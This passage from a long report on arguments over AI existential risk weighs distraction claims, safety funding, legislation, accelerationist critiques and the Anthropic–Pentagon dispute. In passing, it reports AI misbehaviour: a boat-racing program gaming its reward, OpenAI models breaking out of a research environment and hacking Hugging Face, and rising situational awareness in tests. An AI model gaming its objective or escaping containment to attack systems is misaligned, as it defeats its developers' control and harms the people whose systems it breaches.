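| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
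| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. They did not reliably reduce worry about immediate harm, and in the first study they slightly increased it. Only one result favours the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated how much immediate harms would matter if they happened 0.42 points lower. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after adjustment, and the larger third study found a small change in the opposite direction. Participants in the third study also rated immediate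 harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

So reading about extinction does not seem to use up a person's capacity to worry about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give another reason to doubt that it does. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that campaigns built on extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation, while concern rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. A message that moves people so little is unlikely to crowd out the ones that move them more. (This is also awkward for the catastrophic-risk advocates, who had spent years on the less effective message.)

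The experiments showed participants only five headlines, far fewer than people see over years of news coverage. The participants were volunteers from Prolific, not a representative sample of voters. Because the researchers supplied the headlines, the experiments also could not measure whether a newspaper that runs more stories about extinction runs fewer about wrongful arrests.

More importantly, a participant in an experiment can rate both kinds of risk highly without giving anything up, but a senator has to choose which hearing to hold and a foundation which grant to make. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the literature, makes the same distinction. It says the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

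### Money and researchers

AI safety has become well funded by the standards of philanthropy. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, with $1 billion for 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of grantmakers on the Effective Altruism Forum, projected that Longview Philanthropy's giving would rise from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation's from nothing to $250 million. Together the three would give $1.6 billion in 2026.

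The nearest equivalent on the other side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, the money will fund work on democracy, education, labour, the arts and security over five years, at about $100 million a year. That is a sixteenth of what the three safety funders expected to give. But civil-rights groups, universities and government agencies also pay for much of the work on present harms without labelling it AI ethics, so the true ratio is probably a good deal lower than sixteen to one. Even so, these figures do not suggest that the ethics scholars are the better funded side.

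The funding gap is evidence of diversion only if the money spent on safety would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. That is unlikely for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky had already ranked harm to workers lower in 2016, and the fortune behind the organization also pays for global health. If AI safety displaced anything there, it was more likely malaria nets than audits of hiring software. Publicity has not brought in many new donors either. The *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big safety funders had been in the field for a long time and little money had come from recent converts. The OpenAI Foundation is the best candidate for a diversion, since it is new to the field and could have put its $250 million into present harms instead.

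In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics, of which they classed 2,959 as purely ethics, 2,874 as purely safety and 609 as mixed. So researchers had not abandoned ethics research by 2025, at least at these conferences, although the count omits the preprints in which safety researchers publish much of their work.

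AI safety and AI ethics researchers don't often work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of at most five co-authorships connected only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance. The separation is real but modest, and by Roytburg and Miller's keyword count, 51% of authors with two or more papers had worked with ideas from both fields.

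Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how far 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers from safety researchers engaged with the other field. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the model only moderately at first, and substantially after reading its reasons. They found that 95.4% of the papers did not seriously engage with the other field. Few papers rejected the other field's framing outright, but ethics papers were more than four times as likely to do so (1.48% against 0.34%). Some of those ethics papers claimed that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

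Neither study tests whether safety drew researchers away from ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe the "Distraction Argument" as one cause of the split and decline to judge it. Their findings suggest that few established researchers switched fields entirely. But a doctoral student who chose safety in 2023 might have chosen ethics if the funding and press coverage had gone elsewhere, and nobody seems to have counted such students.

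"Safety research" is also a poor measure of talk about extinction, because much of this research concerns reliability, hostile inputs and the inner workings of models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields work on opaque systems, bad benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. A safety grant may well pay for a tool that someone later uses to look for racial bias.

### What lawmakers did

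If extinction had taken over the legislative agenda, it should appear in government documents. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) sorted 684 federal AI documents by the risks they covered. The documents date from January 2020 to January 2026 and include bills that never passed. Some of the counts follow.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Documents with detailed measures |
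|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
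| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentrated power | 21 | 1 |

AI that pursues its own goals, the danger most people associate with doomers, appears in fewer than 6% of the documents. Privacy appears in almost five times as many and discrimination in more than twice as many. Catastrophic-risk advocates also worry about misuse, though, and the two categories closest to it, dangerous capabilities and mass harm, each appear in more documents than discrimination does. But those categories include ordinary cyberattacks and many other threats that the Pentagon would care about even without effective altruists' influence.

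The critics are right that Washington has neglected labour, the environment and concentrated power. But it has neglected loss of control about as badly, so it is hard to see how attention to that risk caused the neglect of the others. Hung and colleagues suggest instead that lawmakers find it hard to agree on distributive questions. Their counts rely on a language model's sorting, give a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order, and omit general laws on civil rights or employment. The counts also combine six years, so they can't show whether attention to discrimination fell after the warnings of 2023.

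States have passed far more AI laws than Congress, and very few of those state laws are about catastrophe. Of the 144 AI laws that states enacted in 2025, *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 67 on deepfakes and only two on the safety of the most capable ("frontier") models. Those two, in California and New York, require developers to publish or share safety plans. Legislators have not neglected deepfake pornography, one of the harms that Hanna and Bender raise most often. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025) counted 174 deepfake laws since 2019, 80 from states under full Republican control and 69 from states under full Democratic control.

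The pattern continued in 2026. States had enacted 109 more AI laws by 1 July (Brennen 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots and at least six with health insurers' use of AI. On frontier models, Connecticut had protected whistleblowers and Illinois legislators had passed a bill requiring yearly outside audits.

In the same months, broad protection against algorithmic discrimination suffered what Brennen calls a "near total collapse". Colorado, which had enacted such a law in 2024, cut it back severely. Brennen points to the influence of President Trump, who in December 2025 ordered officials to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". The order spared child safety and data centres, and states moved towards those subjects. His administration also opposed state laws on frontier models. The collapse is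 the worst defeat the ethics scholars have suffered in the states, and it would be the best example of the distraction claim if extinction talk had caused it.

The number of laws passed doesn't fully show where legislators' attention went. A bill on frontier models may take more of a legislature's time than a dozen on deepfakes, and the two safety laws of 2025 got much of the press coverage. Opponents of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, argued against it by claiming that such risks distract from present harms. But no one has measured how many hours of hearings or staff work went to extinction, or what legislators would have done with those hours. Schumer's question about P(doom) shows that the subject reached the Senate's leadership, but not whether a bill on wrongful arrests failed as a result.

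### Advertising and blame

Bender restated the advertising argument in May 2026, when the BBC asked why AI companies want people to be afraid of them. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her calling the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". In her paraphrase, the companies tell people to look over here and never mind the environmental destruction and exploited labour.

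This criticism has some merit. Talk of extinction makes an AI company sound worth investing in and gets its executives meetings with heads of government. It may also help the company avoid blame. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of how computers obscure responsibility: many people contribute to a system, licences disclaim liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and the machine itself is easy to blame. Talk of rogue AI makes the last problem worse. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a headline about machines escaping could lead readers to forget the managers who decided what the agents could access.

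Warning of extinction is an odd way to advertise, though. A firm that has said publicly that its technology could kill everyone will struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen a smaller disaster. It has also given legislators a reason to demand licences and audits. Promising to cure cancer would advertise the same power without these risks, and plenty of executives prefer it. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 extinction statement while selling AI in the same market, so the companies evidently disagree about whether such warnings are good for business.

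How a company acts when a warning would hurt its interests is better evidence. OpenAI's chief executive signed the 2023 statement, but the company then opposed early state bills on frontier models, as Bender and Hanna would predict. It later endorsed the Illinois bill, including mandatory audits, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups. A cynic can explain the endorsement too, since OpenAI may prefer one strict standard to fifty different ones, but then the same theory explains both opposition and support.

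*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions the critics' claim that talk of extinction increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation, it argues, is that ChatGPT increased investment, which then made people worry about where the technology was going. It also notes that companies talk a good deal about the immediate harms that could hurt their brands, and that OpenAI's agreements with staff restricted discussion of every kind of harm. A company trying to steer the conversation towards extinction would have wanted its former employees to speak freely about that risk. The analysis concedes that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract people from current harms.

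The advertising argument is weakest for people with nothing to sell. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Hanna told KQED that boosters and doomers are often the same people or move in the same circles. Her example was *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one of the two endings kills everyone, and she placed its lead author at OpenAI. But that author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from OpenAI a year before *AI 2027* appeared. He had also refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. He was therefore not marketing OpenAI. Academics and campaigners can still gain grants, readers and status from a frightening message, as critics of AI can from a reassuring one, but that is a much weaker charge.

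This objection is weaker against the charge of criti-hype than against the charge of marketing, because criti-hype doesn't depend on motive. Vinsel's targets included academics and journalists who sincerely disliked the companies they were helping. Hinton could be honest and still help Google sell its products, if he is exaggerating what they can do.

Whether he is exaggerating depends on what the technology can do. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin, and "even nonexistent". The evidence that AI could cause extinction is necessarily still indirect. But the attack on Hugging Face gave some support to the companies' claims that their systems are powerful. If the systems are that capable, a warning about them is not hype, even when it helps the share price.

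The evidence therefore undermines the claim that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms, and it gives little support to the claim that lawmakers legislated on extinction instead. The critics are right that companies can profit from making their technology sound dangerous and can blame it to avoid responsibility, but this doesn't explain why so many people outside these companies give the same warning. Critics would now need to study whether the warnings drew new donors, young researchers or legislators' time away from present harms, which nobody has properly tested.

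## What do accelerationists and their political allies say against "doomers"?

On 6 June 2023, a week after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, published *Why AI Will Save the World*, his reply to people who feared AI. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, reported that the essay ran to nearly 7,000 words and told people to stop "freaking out". The essay contains early versions of the five arguments the tech right has used ever since: that the danger is imaginary, that safety rules protect big companies, that donors pay people to raise the alarm, that safety is a cover for censorship, and that the real threat is China.

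Andreessen denied that AI would kill everyone, ruin society, destroy jobs or deepen inequality, but he agreed that it would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He proposed enforcing existing laws, which forbid making a bioweapon, and using AI for defence. Misuse is one of the two routes to disaster that Karnofsky described in 2016, so Andreessen and the catastrophic-risk advocates disagree more about the remedy than the danger. A law against bioweapons won't deter someone who expects to die using one, so many advocates want developers to test models for such misuse before releasing them.

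### The case for going faster

Four months later, Andreessen (2023) explained in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* why accelerationists want faster technological progress. He thinks only technology can sustain economic growth, because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited. Markets turn inventions into cheaper goods, which leaves people with money to spend on other things, and that spending pays for more inventions. Andreessen calls this cycle the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, and defines accelerationism as deliberately driving it forward. He thinks AI could speed up the cycle because it supplies intelligence, which every other invention needs. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create, which would mean the public gains far more from AI than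 investors do.

This is essentially e/acc's argument, and Andreessen acknowledged its influence. His list of "patron saints" begins with the accounts of Beff Jezos and another pseudonymous e/acc leader, ahead of Adam Smith. His best historical example is nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe, for stopping the West from building reactors that would have given it clean energy.

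The most quoted claim in Andreessen's manifesto is that preventing AI from saving a life is "a form of murder". By the same reasoning, releasing a dangerous system too early would also be murder. Deciding how fast to go requires counting the deaths that haste would cause as well as those that delay would cause, and the two sides disagree mainly about the deaths from haste. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* objected instead that hardly anyone opposes technology as such. People disagree about who should decide how to use it, and Andreessen wants to leave that to markets, where investors like him have the most say.

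Andreessen also wrote that a "demoralization campaign" had worked against technology for sixty years under various names. His list of those names begins with "existential risk" and later includes "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", so he was attacking both the catastrophic-risk advocates and the AI ethics scholars who criticise them. His June essay had also attacked both groups, describing the "AI safety expert" and the "AI ethicist" as people paid to be doomers. Gebru, an AI ethicist, and Torres place Andreessen in the same TESCREAL bundle as Yudkowsky.

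### Is the danger imaginary?

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called the idea that AI might decide to kill us a category error. He argued that evolution made animals fight to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, has no goals, and will no more come alive "than your toaster will". Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from a fellow investor, complained that he had fitted a record number of questionable assumptions into one short sentence and spent the rest of his effort psychoanalysing his opponents.

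The main problem with the toaster argument is that AI doesn't have to be alive to be dangerous. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech to a conference in Berkeley, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) recalled a program that he and Dario Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. Researchers had trained it to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, it circled a spot where it could hit the same high-scoring barrel again and again, crashing into walls and catching fire. The program had no desires in the human sense, but it pursued the wrong goal very persistently. A more recent case was more serious, though far short of extinction. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and then hacked Hugging Face, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for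 AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

Andreessen's better argument was that nobody could test the doomers' hypothesis. He asked what would falsify it and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, is the most careful version of this argument. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Mechanize complained that the book relies on parables, including one about a fictional company and its AI, "Mink", instead of evidence that current training methods produce alien motives. It asked for a theory whose predictions researchers could check on today's systems before trusting what it implies about later ones, and did not demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

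That is a reasonable demand, and catastrophic-risk advocates can partly meet it. They expected AI systems to exploit flaws in how people score them, and the boat did. They also expected more capable systems to get better at recognising their own situation, and Clark noted that signs of this jumped in Anthropic's tests of a 2025 model. These correct predictions make it more plausible that a superintelligence would be hard to control, but they don't justify near-certainty that it would kill everyone. Mechanize's objection is therefore stronger against Yudkowsky than against someone who puts the risk at 5%. The lack of a test is not a reason to build a superintelligence either. Gebru and Torres also think nobody can properly test a general AI system, and they conclude that nobody should build one.

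Andreessen also described AI risk as a cult, with a coming apocalypse and a group of devout survivors. Amodei concedes part of this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, used language reminiscent of religion, and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was inevitable. But he was criticising how some people had argued, and he still regards the risks as serious.

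The tech right doesn't consistently believe that the danger is imaginary. In mid-2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast spent part of an episode attacking doomers. In an exasperated reply, *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, Mowshowitz (2025) noted that they had repeatedly agreed that existential risk was real, although they sometimes seemed to mean a risk to jobs.

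### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's second argument comes from the economics of regulation. When America banned alcohol in the 1920s, some Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited by selling illegal liquor. Andreessen thinks most reform movements contain both sincere campaigners, who supply the moral case, and profiteers, who write the rules and win. As an example, he pointed to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and wrote that those banks are now much larger.

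In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress to license the most capable models, which made him an obvious example of Andreessen's "bootlegger". Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* that Andreessen made the charge against large AI companies a month after the essay. His firm, a16z, later extended it to campaigners in *The Precautionary Empire*, which claims that advocacy groups often help entrench incumbents while using the language of public protection.

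The mechanism is real, since a company with 10,000 employees can spare a few to fill in forms, which a company with ten can't. But Andreessen admits that it works "even when the Baptists are right", so it doesn't show whether they are right. It is a reason to write safety rules carefully, with exemptions for small firms. It would be a reason to have no rules only if careful drafting always failed.

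Sacks brought the argument into government. On 14 October 2025, the day after Clark published his Berkeley speech, Sacks accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" harming start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

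The speech was meant to frighten. Clark compared humanity to a child who sees a shape in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a real creature instead of a pile of clothes. But the policies he asked for were mild. He wanted the public to force AI companies, including his own, to share data about jobs, monitor their effects on mental health and publish what they knew about misaligned systems. If his company had wanted to keep out competitors, it would have asked for a licensing requirement that they couldn't meet.

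Clark called the attack "perplexing". In The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he says that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had set out its differences politely and with evidence. He compared transparency rules to food and medicine labels, and argued that simple rules, with thresholds to protect start-ups, would be good for everyone. He also used Andreessen's nuclear example for the opposite purpose, arguing that if companies were open now, AI might escape the harsh regulation that followed public alarm about reactors. A week later, Amodei (2025) emphasised his agreement with Vice President Vance in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*.

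Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", which seems right. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a safety campaigner who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks that their work on AI makes building it respectable for everyone else. Shapira's complaint is harder for the company to answer than Sacks's, and Shapira wants far more regulation.

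### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks shifted his criticism from the company to the donors. Early in the month he joined Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, for a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), a podcast episode about the "regulatory capture playbook". He then posted on X that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. Eva Roytburg's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) summarised his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion on propaganda. Sacks took the figure from research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who tracks the funding of AI safety groups. Earlier in the year he had used the name "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex" when he accused Barack Obama of furthering its "influence operation" by reposting a warning about job losses.

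Sacks was right that a few people provide most of the money. Moskovitz's foundation is by far the largest donor. Others include Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. If a senator hears from a dozen safety groups, the same fortune may well fund all of them, and the senator would be right to want to know that. But much of the $1 billion paid for technical research, and "propaganda" is a poor description of that. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported nonpartisan work and thought AI had enormous potential to speed up science.

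The claim about public opinion is much weaker. Sacks's evidence was a survey in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The gap could have many causes. Two months later, Sacks himself said at Davos that optimism about AI was lower across Western countries generally, which donors to American think tanks are unlikely to have caused. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which aren't the dangers the billionaires talk about. The message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that if donors did spend a billion dollars making Americans afraid of superintelligence, it had little effect.

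The donors' opponents also have money at stake. According to Michigan Public (2025), Sacks sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI but relied on ethics waivers to make AI policy while keeping other technology investments. He was also helping to shape the executive order against state AI laws. Investors on his side finance super PACs, and Anthropic has given $20 million to a committee on the other side. Rejecting the arguments of anyone who takes money from an interested party would exclude almost everyone in the debate.

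### Losing the race to China

At the end of his essay, Andreessen called a Chinese victory in AI "the single greatest risk". He believes the Chinese Communist Party wants to use AI to control China's population and intends to export that system. He proposed that America respond as Reagan did to the Soviet Union, by trying to win outright.

Sacks took this argument to the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he called the doomer mindset a "self-inflicted injury" and warned that America could lose the AI race because of "a fit of pessimism" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). He gave two examples, Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to stop building data centres and the prospect of "1,200 different AI laws in the states". The second was a considerable exaggeration, since the states enacted 144 AI laws in 2025 and most had nothing to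 do with how fast anyone could train a model.

Sacks's opponents have two practical replies. Kahn points out that China already has AI laws, and that its rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's. Some of the people Sacks attacks are also more hawkish about China than he is. In December 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) set out Anthropic's views on how to stay ahead for a Senate subcommittee. A month later, when the administration had decided to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, Amodei said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", a remark that Thompson put to Clark in an interview. The decision leaves the administration, which believes China must not win, in a weak position to accuse others of helping Beijing.

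Neither reply helps people who want to halt AI development. If America alone paused for six months, China would presumably catch up, which is a serious objection to any halt without a treaty. Sacks tends to use the same argument against publishing safety plans, where it is much weaker because publishing one takes a few employees a few weeks.

The China argument also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it. On the *All-In* episode that Mowshowitz reviewed, one speaker put China's chance of winning at 30% and the existential risk from AI somewhat lower. Mowshowitz disagreed with both numbers but thought the position reasonable for someone who worked on both problems and remembered that one outcome was much worse. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody could control a superintelligence will think the race has no winner and won't care much which country is ahead.

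### Censorship, "woke AI" and the Pentagon

In his essay, Andreessen warned readers not to "let the thought police suppress AI". He had watched governments and activists press social media companies to remove hate speech and misinformation, and he believed that every such system grows until it suppresses ordinary opinions. He thought control over AI would matter even more, because people would eventually use it to run nearly everything. He misused the term "AI alignment", applying it to people worried about offensive output, when researchers mostly use it for the problem of making AI do what its developers intend. But his underlying worry is sensible, because someone has to decide what a chatbot will refuse to say, and that person will have a great deal of influence.

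In 2025, the *All-In* hosts also blamed effective altruists and the Biden administration for "woke AI", such as the Google image generator that drew a black George Washington. Mowshowitz replied that Google had done this on its own and that effective altruists mostly don't care about diversity programmes. After Sacks accused Anthropic of making "woke AI" too, Amodei denied that its models were politically biased. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* covered the episode with some amusement.

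In February 2026 the argument reached the Pentagon, which had been negotiating with Anthropic for months over how the armed forces could use Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted access for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic asked for two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). Hegseth set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on 27 February, as Fortune (2026) reported, and threatened to label the company a "supply-chain risk", which would force military contractors to cut ties with it.

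That Friday, Hegseth announced on X that he was doing so. In his message, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Department of War*, he accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", said that it had cloaked itself in "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", and called its terms of service "defective altruism". The dispute had very little to do with effective altruism. Someone could support the company's two exceptions without holding any view about extinction or future generations, and Hanna and Bender, who are dismissive of effective altruists, also list surveillance among AI's harms. Hegseth used the movement's name to insult a company with well-known ties to it.

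He had a point about authority. Many people would rather have elected governments than software companies decide what an army may do, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. But the supply-chain label went well beyond switching suppliers, because the government normally reserves it for companies from hostile countries. Duffy called it "a power play aimed at destroying the company" in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Coons (2026), a Democrat, defended the two exceptions as common sense in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*. The conservative magazine National Review called the decision "boneheaded" in *By Barring Anthropic, the Pentagon Shoots America in the Foot*.

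Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, then objected that Claude has a "different policy preference" built into it, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. That should have worried Andreessen, because the government was punishing a company partly for its model's values. His 2023 essay had predicted something close to this, though he expected the thought police to be left-wing. Sacks has worried about either party having state power over AI. When politicians proposed in June that the government take a stake in AI companies, Fortune (2026) quoted him warning of "a CCP-style social credit system". Later that day, Trump said he was discussing a partnership roughly like the one proposed.

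### Who would have gained from California's SB 53?

By the spring of 2026 Sacks had left his post as AI czar and become co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. He was more generous to Anthropic on the *All-In* episode of 27 March than he had been before. According to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative media watchdog, he allowed that the company's motives might be ideological and not a wish to shut out competitors. But he said its policies were still "a form of regulatory capture", because they would protect big companies from new entrants.

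This change matters because outsiders can't easily check a claim about motives, such as his October accusation that Anthropic had a strategy based on fear-mongering. By March he was making a claim about what the rules would do, which anyone can check by looking at a bill.

Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 seems to have provoked the October attack. The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed at the end of September 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and protects employees who report dangers. The heaviest duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model pays nothing. The law's costs therefore fall on a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and those costs are tiny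 compared with the cost of training a model that large.

The lobbying doesn't fit the theory either. If the bill had protected incumbents, they should have supported it. Anthropic was the only major AI company to do so in public, and OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it". The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, which represent many large technology companies, lobbied against it. Anthropic had already published a safety plan, which would make the law less expensive for it than for a rival without one, but OpenAI and Google had published plans too. Anthropic's record on SB 1047, the stricter California bill of 2024, is also awkward for Sacks, because it suggests the company wanted less regulation of itself. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic asked for major changes to soften that bill, got them, and still declined to endorse it.

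Few of the states' new AI laws dealt with the safety of frontier models, which also makes it hard to hold Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation. Clark told reporters that the company would have preferred a single federal standard and had backed SB 53 because Congress was slow.

The capture argument therefore fails for this bill. Legislators could lower the thresholds later, and a successful start-up will eventually cross them, but the same is true of almost any rule with an exemption.

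The argument is stronger against licensing. In March Sacks complained mainly about a "permissioning regime", in which a company would need Washington's approval to release a model or sell chips abroad. SB 53 requires no such approval. A small firm might run out of money while it waited for a licence. The dispute resumed in August 2026, when Amodei answered criticism from the investor Gavin Baker. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed down the leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage, and that many of the rules it had favoured exempted firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Sacks responded that any AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the agencies that issue American driving licences, and that new models would wait in long queues for approval.

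Kahn took Amodei's side, observing that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they have to follow more rules than AI companies do. The comparison is a little too favourable to regulation, since opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars' worth of chips. But that difference also weakens Sacks's case, because the price of chips already keeps most newcomers out of frontier AI, and a licence would add comparatively little to that barrier.

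Sacks's argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't monitor how people use them or recall them, so a licence that required either would amount to a ban. That would benefit companies that sell access to closed models, including Anthropic. Amodei says he wants "rules of the road" that leave room for open models while addressing their particular risks, but he hasn't explained how a regulator would do both.

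## Did the right take its arguments from the left?

The right took its arguments about money partly from the left. Conservative writers who attack effective altruism's role in AI policy have reused reporting that relied on AI ethics scholars, sometimes quoting the same sentences. There is little sign that the right needed the left to arrive at most of the other arguments they share.

Citations and shared unusual words are the best evidence that the right borrowed from the left. Borrowing is also more plausible if people on the right read a writer who reads the left. Timing mostly helps to rule borrowing out, since the right can't have taken an argument from the left if the right made it first.

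### Politico's report on the Washington fellows

The arguments are easiest to trace from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on 13 October 2023. *Catalogue of Politico Reports and Other Cited Articles*, a LessWrong post, lists it as part of a series on effective altruism's influence that the reporter Brendan Bordelon began late that year. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped start with nearly $3 million. Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing regime with Hawley. Blumenthal's fellow had come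 straight from OpenAI.

A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for such fellows, and other groups do it too. But Open Philanthropy also funded much of the outside expertise that Congress consults. It had given the think tank RAND more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million since 2019.

Much of the criticism in the article came from two AI researchers concerned with present harms. Deborah Raji, of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that the network would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licensing would help OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could manage it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown professor who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that Congress might give technology only "one shot" before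 losing interest. He called the network's influence "all kind of hidden". So one mainstream article contained the complaints about distraction, regulatory capture and secret money, all from scholars who wanted more regulation of AI companies.

Horizon's director replied that the programme did not select for belief in catastrophic risk or send fellows to particular offices. In a 2022 document that Bordelon had found, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in such risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity. An Open Philanthropy spokesman argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Clark, of Anthropic, had come out against licensing in June because it "looks like picking winners", which counts against the idea that the network was working on Anthropic's behalf.

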